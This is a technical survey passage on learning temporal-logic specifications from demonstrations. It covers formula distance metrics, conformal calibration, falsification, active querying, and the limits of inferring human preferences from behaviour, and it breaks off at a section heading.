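Researchers start with a known formula, generate traces that satisfy it, and give the learner the traces but not the formula. They then compare the learned formula with the known one. Roy and colleagues checked only whether the learned formula was at least as specific as the known one. A distance measure also shows how much the two formulas differ.

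In *Metrics for Signal Temporal Logic Formulae*, Madsen, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2018) define two such distances. One is the *directed Pompeiu–Hausdorff distance* from formula A to formula B, which is the largest gap between any trace that A accepts and the nearest trace to it that B accepts. The gap between two traces is their largest difference at any moment. The distance is zero exactly when B accepts everything that A accepts.

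Measured from the learned formula to the true one, this distance gives the worst overgeneralization. Measured the other way, it gives the worst undergeneralization. For the turning car, suppose the true rule is F[0,6](speed ≤ 9) and no car can exceed 40:

| Learned rule | Learned to true | True to learned |
|---|---|---|
| F[0,6](speed ≤ 8) | 0 | 1 |
| F[0,6](speed ≤ 14) | 5 | 0 |
| G[0,6](speed ≤ 14) | 5 | 26 |

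The distance of 26 comes from a car that travels at 40 and slows to 9 only at the end of the turn. The true rule accepts this car, but the "always" rule would require it to go 26 slower for most of the turn. Madsen and colleagues compute the distance with an optimisation program that searches for a trace that satisfies one formula and violates the other by as much as possible.

Their other distance, the *symmetric difference*, measures how much behaviour one formula allows and the other rejects, combining both kinds of error in one number. To calculate it, they draw each formula as boxes on a plot of value against time and measure the area covered by only one formula's boxes.

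This calculation can understate how permissive a formula is. In one of the published examples, formula A keeps a signal between 0.2 and 0.4 throughout, while formula B does not restrict the signal between times 10 and 12. Values range from 0 to 1, so B allows an extra area of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 in that gap. The published calculation counts 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 because it treats the gap as a region where B has no boxes. The directed distance from B to A does reflect the gap, with a value of 0.6.

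Madsen and colleagues used both distances to test a method that uses a grid to learn from positive examples. As Bartocci and colleagues describe it, the method divides the plot of value against time into cells, marks the cells that the signals pass through, and groups similar signals. For each group, it requires the signal to stay between the lowest and highest marked cells in each column. The method accepts too much when the grid is coarse and overfits when it is fine.

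The test confirmed this. As the grid became finer, the larger of the two directed distances fell and then rose, while the symmetric difference tended to keep falling. An engineer choosing the grid by symmetric difference alone would therefore have missed the overfitting. Someone with only real recordings can't calculate either measure, because both require the true formula.

### Adding a calibrated margin

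The simplest way to reduce false rejections is to loosen the thresholds a little. One way to choose how much is *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that ranks a new case among held-out ones. O'Sullivan and colleagues show that this ranking is a scenario problem with one adjustable number.

Robustness can serve as the number to rank. Madsen and colleagues note that, in a formula without negations, loosening every threshold by ε raises the robustness of every trace by ε. An engineer can therefore proceed as follows:

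1. Learn the formula, including its structure, from one set of traces.
2. Compute its robustness on 99 further acceptable traces.
3. If the lowest value is negative, say −0.3, loosen every threshold by 0.3.

A new trace violates the loosened formula only if its original robustness is lower than that of all 99 held-out traces, which happens with probability at most 1/100. This bound holds whether the formula has one threshold or 24, because step 2 reduces each trace to a single number. But the method also loosens thresholds that already fitted well, by an amount that depends on the units.

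Calafiore compared a single margin with separate margins in a simulation that predicted a system's output four steps ahead. Each set of margins came from 120 calibration runs. The single margin was slightly tighter overall, but separate margins let the user choose where to be cautious. The four separate margins excluded six extreme values, and their average error rates add up to 10/121, or 8.3%. The measured rate was lower, about 6%, as one would expect if some runs exceeded several margins at once.

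A controller that had to keep its output below a limit behaved differently depending on which steps had wider safety margins, even with the same total risk budget. With narrow margins at the later steps, it used an average input of 0.35 and broke the limit 1.7% of the time. With wide margins at those steps, it used an average input of 0.24 and broke the limit 0.25% of the time.

In specification mining, the downside of a margin is harder to see, because recordings of acceptable behaviour don't show when the loosened rule starts to accept dangerous turns.

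### Letting some recordings violate the rule

A learner can also ignore the r most extreme traces and set its threshold at the highest value among the rest. The average rejection rate is then (r + 1)/(n + 1) for n traces, so keeping it at 1% takes 99 traces if the learner ignores none and 999 if it ignores nine.

The extra data make the rejection rate less variable. The chance that the true rate exceeds 2% is 13.5% with 99 traces and none ignored, but about 0.5% with 999 traces and nine ignored. Ignoring nine traces also allows for up to nine recordings in which the driver made a mistake. However, if all 999 drivers behaved acceptably, the rule rejects nine turns that are known to be fine.

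The engineer must fix r, the number of discarded samples, before looking at the data. O'Sullivan and colleagues criticise an earlier application of the scenario approach in which this number depended on the samples, because the bound doesn't cover that case.

Bartocci and colleagues describe a method for unlabelled data that makes the trade-off part of the search. The method minimises the number of signals that violate the formula, separates those signals as far as possible from the rest, and penalises formulas that many signals satisfy by a wide margin. The penalty keeps it from choosing the formula "true". The method assumes that abnormal signals are rare and look different from normal ones, so it will also exclude a correct emergency stop that is rare and looks unusual.

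### The measured cost of tightening

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes*, measured what tightening does to held-out traces. They learned one formula for each class of behaviour, then kept its structure and time windows and moved only the thresholds. The adjustment used TeLEx's score P, along with penalties for violating the formula and for confusing the classes. The table gives the share of test traces that violated the formula for their own class:

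| Data | Classes | Before tightening | After tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel tracks | 3 | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Synthetic paths | 7 | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| Robot-arm tasks | 12 | 28.3% | 29.2% |

The vessel result is the most informative because, for the other two datasets, the selection procedure kept a model from just after tightening began, when the formulas had barely changed. Reducing the penalty for violations to a quarter of its value raised the vessel figure to 24.3%.

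The robot data also show that a formula can fail badly while its classifier seems to work. For the task of rotating an object, the learned height limit lay slightly outside the range of the recordings, and every test trace violated it. The classifier still identified 71% of those traces correctly, because it assigns each trace to the class it fits best, even if the fit is poor.

Wang and colleagues learned each of these formulas from positive examples of its own class and negative examples from the other classes. When they removed the negative examples on the synthetic data, every trace satisfied the formulas for all the classes, not just its own. The resulting formulas would have scored perfectly on a check based only on acceptance, even though they could not distinguish the classes.

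### Conformal guarantees about labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, built conformal prediction into the training of a network that learns formulas. They collected 2,000 simulated robot-arm trajectories for each of two tasks, labelled each as a success or a failure, and used 60% for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. Adding the conformal step to the same network reduced the misclassification rate from 1.25% to 0.50% on the easier task (from five mistakes to two among 400 test trajectories) and from 5.38% to 2.18% on the other.

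The method needs the labelled failures. For each new trajectory, it returns a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. This guarantee holds even if the formula is uninformative, because the set can contain both "success" and "failure". The guarantee therefore doesn't limit how often the formula itself rejects a success.

The harder task was to put block A and then block B in a basket. The learned formula requires block A to stay inside a box from step 24 to step 38. It leaves out block B because A's position was enough to separate most successes from failures in the data. Used as a monitor, the formula would accept a run in which block B never reached the basket.

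*Learning Temporal Logic Predicates from Data with Statistical Guarantees* (Soroka, Sinha and Lall, 2025) also gives finite-sample guarantees. According to Li and colleagues, these guarantees cover future trajectories, but only for simple conditions.

Wang and colleagues also found that a guarantee can hold overall but fail badly for one group. They aimed for sets that contained the right class 90% of the time. With one threshold for all the synthetic data, six classes met the target, but the rate for the seventh was only 46%. A separate threshold for each class raised that to 87%. Similarly, a specification can have a low overall false-alarm rate but a high one for a rare manoeuvre. Calibrating each manoeuvre separately prevents this but takes more data. The robot-arm set had 456 calibration traces for twelve tasks, or about 38 per task, and with 38 traces the rank argument can't guarantee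 a false-alarm rate below 1/39, or 2.6%.

### Recordings that contain errors

A specification sometimes rejects acceptable driving because a sensor recorded it incorrectly. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) handles this by replacing each recorded trace with a group of traces that might have really happened. The group contains every trace that differs from the recording in at most a given number of true-or-false entries. For a recording with two instants and two propositions, allowing one error gives a group of five. The learner looks for the smallest formula that correctly classifies at least one trace in each group, though it may fail on a limited share of the groups. It uses both positive and negative traces.

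The tests used traces from known formulas, with some entries corrupted. In a heating and cooling example, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of four tests, the method instead learned that whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied. The learned rule accepts a hot, occupied room where the air conditioning never comes on, which the true rule forbids. It also rejects cooling an empty room, even though that is acceptable under the true rule.

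Fahim and colleagues also tested the method on six common patterns. They report that it recovered parts of the temporal structure in five, and they consider its formulas closer to the targets than those of an earlier method. But none of the six learned formulas accepts the same traces as its target. Two are too loose, three are too strict, and one is both. For the target "x₀ never happens", for example, the learned formula is too loose because it only rules out x₀ at the first instant. Fahim and colleagues leave a numerical comparison with the targets to future work, and distances between formulas would provide one.

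When a learner has no negative traces, requiring its rule to accept only one possible version of each recording makes a tight rule tighter. Suppose the turning car's recorded minimum of 8 could be wrong by up to 0.5 in either direction. The learner can then set α to 7.5, which rejects the car if its true minimum was 8. Requiring the rule to accept every possible version gives α = 8.5, which accepts the car for any error in that range.

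## Supplying the missing violations through queries and simulation

In addition to using recordings of acceptable behaviour, a learner may be able to run a simulator to find out what the system can do and ask a person to judge what it should do.

### Proposing a tight rule and trying to break it

*Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2013) uses a simulator to correct rules that are too tight. A journal version with the same title (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) adds further tests. The engineer supplies a template in signal temporal logic and a model of the system in Simulink, a widely used simulation program. The method then repeats three steps:

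1. Find tight values for the blanks that make the formula true of every simulated trace so far.
2. Search for an input that makes the model violate this formula.
3. If the search finds one, add the resulting trace to the collection and go back to step 1. Otherwise, return the formula.

One of their models is a car with a four-speed automatic transmission, and one template sets upper limits on its road speed and engine speed. Suppose the first simulation uses gentle acceleration and peaks at 90 mph and 3,800 rpm. Step 1 returns limits just above those values. Step 2 varies the throttle and finds a run that reaches 110 mph and 4,200 rpm, which breaks both limits. Step 3 adds this run, so the next round starts with limits of about 110 mph and 4,200 rpm.

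The search in step 2, called *falsification*, looks for the input with the lowest robustness, since a negative value means a violation. It describes each input signal by a few numbers, such as the height and timing of a step in the throttle. It then starts from several random points and improves each one by local search.

When a single number described the input, the loop ended after 11 rounds and 120 simulations, with limits of 155.5 mph and 4,857 rpm. With four numbers, it took 35 rounds and 2,362 simulations to reach the same limits. These limits are correct because the car goes fastest at full throttle.

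### The loop describes the system

In the example, the engineers' original requirement was that the car stay below 120 mph and 4,500 rpm, but the model broke both limits. The loop can't learn those limits, because it loosens the formula whenever a run of the model breaks it. Jin and colleagues call such a run a counterexample, but the method then uses it as a positive example, so no trace in the collection ever counts as unacceptable.

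The result is still useful as a description. Jin and colleagues suggest using mined rules to understand old, undocumented code and to check that a new version of a controller behaves like the old one. But a monitor that enforced the 155.5 mph limit would accept every speed the engineers had wanted to forbid.

The loop can also bring a fault to a person's attention. For an experimental diesel-engine controller with more than 4,000 Simulink blocks, the researchers tried to learn how quickly the intake air pressure settles. After four rounds, the learned settling time had reached almost the end of the simulation, because the search had found a run in which the pressure kept oscillating. The judgement that this run was a violation came from the designers, who confirmed that the oscillation was a bug caused by an incorrect value in a lookup table.

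A failed search doesn't prove that the rule holds for the model. In another test, the template required the transmission to stay in second gear for at least some minimum time after shifting into it. The result depended on the number of random starting points:

| Starting points | Simulations | Learned minimum time in second gear |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 | 1.05 s |
| 100 | 243 | 0.137 s |
| 1,000 | 1,246 | 0.059 s |

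In the first two rows, the loop had stopped finding counterexamples even though shorter stays existed. Gears are whole numbers, so a small change in the input often leaves robustness unchanged and gives the local search no direction to follow. For general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, no algorithm can always decide whether a violating input exists.

The number of simulations needed also depends on the search method. In the 2013 tests, one falsifier needed 18,284 simulations to establish that the car takes at least 12.2 seconds to reach 100 mph, and another needed 411. *Active Requirement Mining of Bounded-Time Temporal Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) tries to reduce this number with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the results of untried inputs and so helps choose the next simulation.

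A simulator can label violations if someone has already written a requirement for the system's output. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) uses this to learn which inputs are safe. In one example, the output must stay between −1 and 1, so the simulator can run each input and label it by whether the output stays in that range. This gives the learner both positive and negative input traces.

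### Asking about a trace on which two rules disagree

A person can label a dangerous trace without anyone performing it. This removes one of the main reasons violations are missing, provided the person can recognise a violation from a description.

Research on learning through questions usually distinguishes membership queries from equivalence queries. A *membership query* asks whether a particular trace is acceptable. An *equivalence query* asks whether a proposed rule is exactly right and, if it isn't, asks for a trace the rule misclassifies. Equivalence queries are powerful, but someone who can't write a temporal formula probably can't check one either.

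Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, therefore ask the teacher only to label traces and, optionally, to answer questions in ordinary language. The learner keeps a *version space*, which is the set of all LTLf formulas up to a size limit that agree with every label so far. It works as follows:

1. Take one of the smallest formulas in the version space as the current hypothesis.
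2. Pick a rival from the version space and look for a trace that one of the two accepts and the other rejects.
3. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, so drop the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, ask the teacher to label the trace, and delete every formula that disagrees with the answer. If this deletes the hypothesis, the rival replaces it.
5. Stop when no remaining rival differs from the hypothesis.

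Suppose the car from the earlier example has logged the traces "turn, slow" and "turn, slow, turn, slow". Both "true" and "every turn is eventually followed by slowing" fit. Only the first accepts the trace "turn", so the learner asks about that trace, and the answer "unacceptable" eliminates "true". A stricter rule, which requires slowing at the very next step after a turn, also fits the logs. It rejects "turn, turn, slow", which the eventual-slowing rule accepts, so the answer "acceptable" eliminates the stricter rule. Queries can therefore correct rules that are too permissive or too strict. Negative traces invented during a search for a small automaton can't do this, since they reflect only the learner's preference for tighter rules.

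If the size limit leaves N formulas with different meanings, the learner asks at most N − 1 questions after the initial sample, because each answer eliminates at least one meaning and correct answers never eliminate the true one. This guarantee holds only if the true formula is within the size limit and the learner compares the hypothesis with every rival.

In practice, one answer usually eliminates many formulas. Roy and Huang tested 36 target formulas five times each. A program that knew the target acted as the teacher, and the learner found a correct formula in all 180 runs. Twenty of the targets allowed arbitrary traces and took 16.2 labels on average, including 10 for random traces at the start. The other 16 came from small simulated worlds, such as a taxi that picks up a passenger, and took an average of 12.5 labels. The largest searches generated 5.1 million formulas.

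In the simulated worlds, a specification counts as correct if it is correct on every trace that the world allows. The taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up, so "deliver" and "pick up, then deliver" are equivalent there, and no question about a possible ride can distinguish them.

Roy and Huang gave the learner a size limit only one above the target's true size, which a real user wouldn't know. Raising the limit from eight to nine for one target increased the number of generated formulas to 31.4 million and the running time to 70 seconds.

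### Questions in ordinary language

A label doesn't show why a trace is unacceptable. Roy and Huang's learner can also ask the teacher whether something unwanted happens, something required is missing, events come in the wrong order, a task is unfinished, or something happens too often or not often enough. If the answer is yes, it can ask for details. In their example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. The teacher's hint that a delivery should follow every pickup reduced the number of labels from 20 to 16.

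The learner can use the type of problem as a hint in two ways. *Ranking* moves formulas that match the hint to the front of the queue, while *pruning* searches only those formulas until none fits the labels. The table gives the average number of labels and the share of runs that found a correct formula when the learner compared all rivals:

| Hint | Labels, arbitrary traces | Labels, simulated worlds | Correct formula found |
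|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 12.5 | 100% in both |
| Correct, ranking | 16.0 | 12.4 | 100% in both |
| Correct, pruning | 14.6 | 10.5 | 100% in both |
| Wrong, ranking | 15.7 | 12.6 | 100% in both |
| Wrong, pruning | 13.7 | 8.8 | 74% and 54% |

Pruning saves about two labels when the hint is right, but a wrong hint can make the learner settle on the wrong formula. Ranking is safer but saves almost no labels. Pruning therefore seems worthwhile only if labels are hard to obtain and the user's explanations are very reliable.

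### When labelled traces single out a formula

Without a limit on formula size, even a perfect teacher may be unable to identify a formula with finitely many labelled traces. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) studies when finitely many are enough. A set of labelled traces *uniquely characterizes* a formula within a class if the formula fits the labels and every other formula in the class that fits them has the same meaning.

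Three labelled traces characterize the rule "the light is on now and at the next instant" among formulas built only from "and" and "next". The trace "on, on" is acceptable, while "off, on" and "on, off" are not. If formulas can also use "or", these traces no longer characterize the rule. The formula "the light is on now and at the next instant, or the horn sounds now" fits the same labels, since the horn is silent in all three traces.

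For finite traces with at least two propositions, ten Cate and colleagues worked out which combinations of logical and temporal operators guarantee that every formula has a finite characterizing set. They found six maximal combinations. One includes "and" and another includes "or", but none includes both, and none includes "until".

No finite set of labelled traces can single out the true rule in full LTLf. For any such set, there is a formula that disagrees with the true rule only on one trace outside the set, and so fits all the labels.

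Smaller languages can fail too. In a language with only "and" and "eventually", suppose the true rule is "at some instant the car is both braking and signalling". A rival rule requires braking, then signalling, alternating for 100 steps, where consecutive steps may happen at the same instant. The rival accepts every trace that the true rule accepts, because one instant with both events satisfies all 100 steps. In a trace with no such instant, each step needs a new instant, so the rival rejects the trace unless it has at least 100 instants. A longer negative trace can eliminate this rival, but not a version with more steps than the trace has instants.

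A size limit removes the problem because it leaves finitely many formulas, and one distinguishing trace is enough to rule out each rival. Roy and Huang's learner can therefore finish.

Positive traces alone can characterize a formula only if the class contains no looser formula, since a looser formula would fit those traces too. So in any class that contains "true", positive traces can single out only "true". But a tell-tale only has to rule out tighter formulas. In the class with only "and" and "next", the single trace "on, on" is a tell-tale for the light rule, but it doesn't characterize the rule because it also fits "the light is on now".

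A learner can get more from each answer by asking about a pattern instead of a single trace. A *schematic example* represents a family of traces, such as "any number of instants, none with both braking and signalling". If a teacher labels that family unacceptable and labels every trace with at least one instant of both braking and signalling acceptable, the two answers identify the braking-and-signalling rule completely. The teacher must be sure that each answer holds for every trace in the family, which is harder than judging one trace.

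### Human corrections in Minecraft

*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) combines a person's answers with those of a language model. It controls an agent in the video game Minecraft and represents both the agent's skills and its standing rules as DFAs. Given an instruction in ordinary language, the language model answers membership queries about whether a trace fits it, and a learning algorithm builds an automaton from the answers.

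For three standing rules, a person also supplied counterexamples, which here means traces that the current automaton classified wrongly:

| Rule | Human counterexamples | States in the final automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep at night | 8 | 9 |
| Mine minerals only at night | 5 | 5 |
| Stay in the windswept forest | 4 | 2 |

These numbers are small, but they don't include the language model's answers, and the learner started with the instruction. All the counterexamples came from one expert, who was also a study author and may have picked unusually informative traces because they knew how the learner works. Another user might need more counterexamples.

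For skills such as mining a particular ore, CEDAR looked for errors in the automaton by running it in the game. The researchers tested this method by introducing errors into correct automata. Running them exposed the errors about 94% of the time on average, but only 49% of the time for emerald ore. As with falsification, the automaton may still contain an error even if a run exposes none.

### What a wrong label does

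Roy and Huang's learner deletes every formula that disagrees with a label, so one wrong label permanently removes the true formula. If the teacher mistakenly accepts the trace "turn", the learner deletes the rule that every turn needs slowing and keeps the formula "true". If each label independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 16 labels is about 28%. The real error rate could be higher, because these questions use traces on which two plausible rules disagree, and people may find those hardest to judge. Roy and Huang leave noisy labels and tests with human users to future work.

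If the teacher answers one question wrongly, later correct answers may not reveal the mistake. Suppose a learner knows that the limit α in F[0,6](speed ≤ α) lies between 8 and 40, and halves the range with each question. If the true limit is 9, the learner asks about turns with lowest speeds of 24, 16, 12, 10 and 9, and five correct answers place α between 9 and 10. If the teacher wrongly accepts 24, the learner then asks about 32, 28, 26 and 25. The teacher correctly rejects all four, and the learner concludes that α is between 24 and 25. The learner can't detect the error from the five answers because they are consistent with each other.

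CEDAR's learning algorithm allows for some errors by the language model. Two partial traces lead to the same state of a DFA if every continuation gets the same label after both. When each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, two such partial traces will appear to differ on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of continuations. The algorithm therefore assigns two partial traces to different states only if their labels disagree more often than the expected error rate would explain, by more than a set margin.

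Counterexamples don't have this protection, because their labels override the language model's answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an incorrect human counterexample can steer the learner towards the wrong rule, and they did not test the learner with incorrect or conflicting counterexamples.

### Questions compared with more demonstrations

A learner that can ask questions may need far fewer recordings. For a rule that joins some of ten yes-or-no conditions with "and", the bound for Valiant's learner was about 2,400 random acceptable examples. A learner that asks questions can instead start from one acceptable example, change one condition at a time, and ask whether the result is still acceptable. The rule requires only the conditions whose change makes the example unacceptable, so ten correct answers identify it exactly.

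The advantage comes partly from choosing which traces to label. Roy and Huang also tested a faster version of their learner that compared the hypothesis with only three rivals per round. In the simulated worlds, it ended with a wrong formula in 135 of 320 runs. Checking each of these formulas against up to 60 randomly generated, labelled traces exposed only three of the 135 errors. Comparing the hypothesis with every rival avoided all the errors and took only two to four more labels per run on average. The undetected errors affected at most 0.2% of random traces, so they would matter little in ordinary use, but they could matter a great deal if those rare traces were the dangerous ones.

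Recordings can accumulate without anyone's attention, but every question takes a person's time. Neither study gives a realistic estimate of that time, because Roy and Huang's teacher was a program and CEDAR's was one of its authors. The effort also depends on the kind of trace. Most people could judge "turn, turn, slow" at a glance, but few could judge a drive from thousands of samples of steering angle, torque and speed. For such signals, a learner would probably have to replay each trace as an animation before asking about it.

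## What violation-free demonstrations reveal about human intent

On the recorded drive along El Camino Real, the driver never went faster than 22.01 with the wheel turned past 0.2, and TeLEx learned this limit as a rule. The pattern has at least four possible explanations. A norm, such as a traffic law, may forbid faster turns. The driver may habitually turn slowly. The car may be unable to turn faster without sliding. Traffic or rain may have slowed everyone down that day. An autonomous car should obey a traffic law, but it has no reason to adopt a limit that came from one driver's habit, another car's grip or one day's conditions.

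### Telling norms from habits and physical limits

Further recordings can help to separate these explanations, even if all of them show acceptable behaviour. The table shows which explanations predict that a new recording will include a faster turn:

| New recording | Norm | Habit | Car's limits | Conditions that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other drivers, same model of car, similar day | No | Yes | No | No |
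| Same driver, car with better grip, similar day | No | No | Yes | No |
| Same driver and car, clear and dry day | No | No | No | Yes |

Recordings of other drivers can separate a norm from a habit, recordings of a car with better grip can separate a norm from the car's limits, and recordings from a clear day can separate a norm from the effect of the conditions. Either of two recordings is enough for each remaining pair. For example, recording another driver or a car with better grip would separate a habit from the car's limits. The log has to include the driver, car and weather, which a trace of only speed and steering angle leaves out.

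If a norm limits turning speed, no row should show faster turns, so the only evidence for the norm is that the other explanations have failed. A habit shared by all the local drivers would produce the same recordings. Seeing a driver fined or honked at for turning faster would distinguish a norm from a habit, but violation-free recordings never include this. Asking a person would be a quicker way to find out.

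More than one explanation can be true at once. If the law allows 25 and the car can reach only 22, the driver will speed up to 25 in a better car. This looks like evidence against a norm unless someone notices that the speed stops rising at 25. Even if we know the driver is following a norm, we can't tell from careful driving whether it forbids only crashes or also the states that make a crash inevitable.

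### Why behaviour does not determine preferences

These tests show what a driver would do in other circumstances, but it is harder to establish what the driver wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) assumes that an observer already knows what a person would do in every situation, so further recordings could add nothing. It models the person as a *reward function*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer has to infer both parts from the known behaviour.

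Any reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because a planner that ignores the reward function could produce the same behaviour. The slow driver might want safety and plan well, want speed and plan terribly, or want nothing and follow a fixed routine. An agent that tries to serve the driver without further assumptions can therefore do very badly. Whatever it does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half of the largest shortfall possible.

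The usual remedy for such ties is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs both parts. They show that three absurd splits are about as simple as any split can be:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Always produces the observed behaviour | Zero for everything |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
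| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

A program that contains the person's behaviour needs only a little extra code to produce any of these splits into a planner and a reward function. No split can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour.

Every sensible way to split behaviour into what a person wants and how they plan also has an opposite, in which both the goal and the planning are reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house that only one pair of hidden cards could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think his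 confidence means he has the better hand. The two motives are exact opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same action. Watching Alice play when she already knows Bob's cards would help distinguish them, but only because people interpret her play using their own assumptions about human motives.

The argument's weakest step is the claim that a reasonable split must be more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and give three reasons for it. A reasonable split has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to shift the price people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and even one person's view can change from one occasion to another. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to make such a split without finding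 one.

These reasons show that a reasonable split is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. If brains really produce behaviour by pursuing goals through a flawed planner, the shortest program for the behaviour may already contain those goals and that planner. The absurd splits would then be slightly longer, because they need the behaviour plus a little extra. The reasoning behind the conjecture may also apply to cases where its conclusion seems false. A physicist could always replace a law and a starting state with a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, yet a preference for simplicity seems to work in physics.

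However, these splits all predict the same behaviour, so we cannot test them by their predictions, as physicists can with rival laws. A reasonable split also has to determine which actions are mistakes, which the shortest program for the behaviour is not guaranteed to do.

A strict preference for the shortest program would reject the reversed twin if reversing both parts takes extra code, but only by a small margin. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, a twin that is five bits longer is 32 times less probable, and no amount of data will change that ratio. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes this point about any two theories with identical predictions. Which twin is right makes no difference to forecasts, but it matters a great deal for a machine that acts on someone's behalf, because the twins imply opposite actions.

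The result that preferences can't be inferred from behaviour alone is solid, but the claim that favouring simpler explanations can't help is plausible but unproven. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about what people want or how rational they are, which observation can't supply. They infer that humans share such assumptions, since people often agree about what someone else wants.

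### From preferences to yes-or-no rules

The problem is smaller for a specification if the learner assumes that every recording is acceptable. This is itself a normative assumption, since it takes for granted that the demonstrator never breaks the rule. The learner can then reject the opposite rule, because every recording violates it. If the learner allows for mistakes, the opposite rule becomes possible again, which is why Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had to exclude rules that the demonstrator satisfies less often than chance.

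The other absurd splits have close counterparts among specifications. A reward of zero for everything corresponds to the specification "true", which treats all behaviour as equally acceptable. A reward for doing exactly what the person does corresponds to a specification that just lists the recorded traces. Assuming perfect compliance doesn't rule out either specification.

The assumption matters only when an engineer turns a description of behaviour into a requirement, and it is especially risky when the learner can influence the demonstrator. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts and then infers from their purchases that they like the products. A car that repeatedly prompts its driver to slow down, and then learns a speed limit from the driver's reduced speed, would make the same mistake.

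### Showing a task and doing it

A demonstrator's purpose also affects what the recordings reveal. A driving instructor who wants to teach that cars must slow to a speed of 9 or less in a turn can brake to exactly 9 to indicate the limit. A commuter who obeys the same rule may always brake to 8, in which case the recordings don't show that 9 is acceptable.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, built a model of this difference in three steps:

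1. A person who is just doing a task usually chooses the actions that earn the most reward.
2. An observer who assumes this works backwards from the actions to a probability for each possible reward function.
3. A teacher anticipates the observer's reasoning. The teacher picks each demonstration with a probability proportional to Lᵏ, where L is the probability that the observer would then give to the right answer and k is how hard the teacher tries.

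Their example is the concept "even numbers". If someone draws three even numbers at random from a finite list, with replacement, the draws (2, 2, 2) and (2, 18, 202) are equally likely. A teacher would choose (2, 18, 202), because a learner who saw 2 three times would probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2".

The same model applies to the turning rule. Suppose an observer knows that the limit is 8, 9 or 10 and considers each equally likely. A turn's lowest speed is a whole number from 6 up to the limit, and ordinary drivers reach each permitted value equally often. Under a limit of 9, an ordinary driver brakes to exactly 9 in 25% of turns. A teacher does so in 37% of turns at k = 1 and 50% at k = 2.

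If the observer then sees five turns, each with a minimum speed of 8, the conclusion depends on what the observer believes about the driver's purpose. An observer who assumes ordinary driving gives the limit of 8 a probability of 76%. One who assumes teaching at k = 1 gives it 90%, since a teacher with a higher limit would probably have shown a 9 or a 10. If the driver is a commuter with a limit of 9 who habitually brakes to 8, both observers are wrong, and the one who assumed teaching is more confident.

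### What people do when they teach

Ho and colleagues tested the model in two experiments, each with 60 people recruited online. In the first, participants moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the goal. The other, the teaching group, earned a bonus based on how well a partner who didn't know the goal did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, some routes made the destination clear earlier than others. The teaching group took one of these clearer routes in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the other group.

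The second experiment is closer to specification mining. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or cost two points, which gives eight possible rules. Participants knew the rule. Those who were just doing the task took efficient routes to the goal, while those who were teaching went out of their way to step on safe colours:

| Average per participant | Doing | Teaching |
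|---|---|---|
| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of later steps on coloured tiles | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

The two groups' total rewards did not differ significantly, so the detours reduced reward only slightly. A standard algorithm for inferring rewards, which does not model teaching, also learned the true values better from the teachers' paths than from the other group's.

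The teachers visit permitted tiles that an efficient route would skip, and this extra variety reduces a miner's undergeneralization. But if every demonstration includes a loop only for emphasis, a miner biased toward tight rules may treat looping as part of the task.

*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), a later study by some of the same researchers, showed human observers 464 demonstrations from this kind of task. The odds of correctly judging whether a colour was safe were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been teaching. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14, but it raised their confidence about as much as the teaching demonstrations did. Observers who wrongly believe that someone is teaching them may therefore become more confident without becoming much more accurate.

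In another experiment, Ho and colleagues added tiles that sometimes let a player jump over a dangerous tile. A teacher could attempt a risky jump only to show that it was possible. Recordings made for teaching can therefore include deliberate risks and failures that someone just doing the task would avoid, so it would be a mistake to treat them all as acceptable.

### When the learner misjudges the purpose

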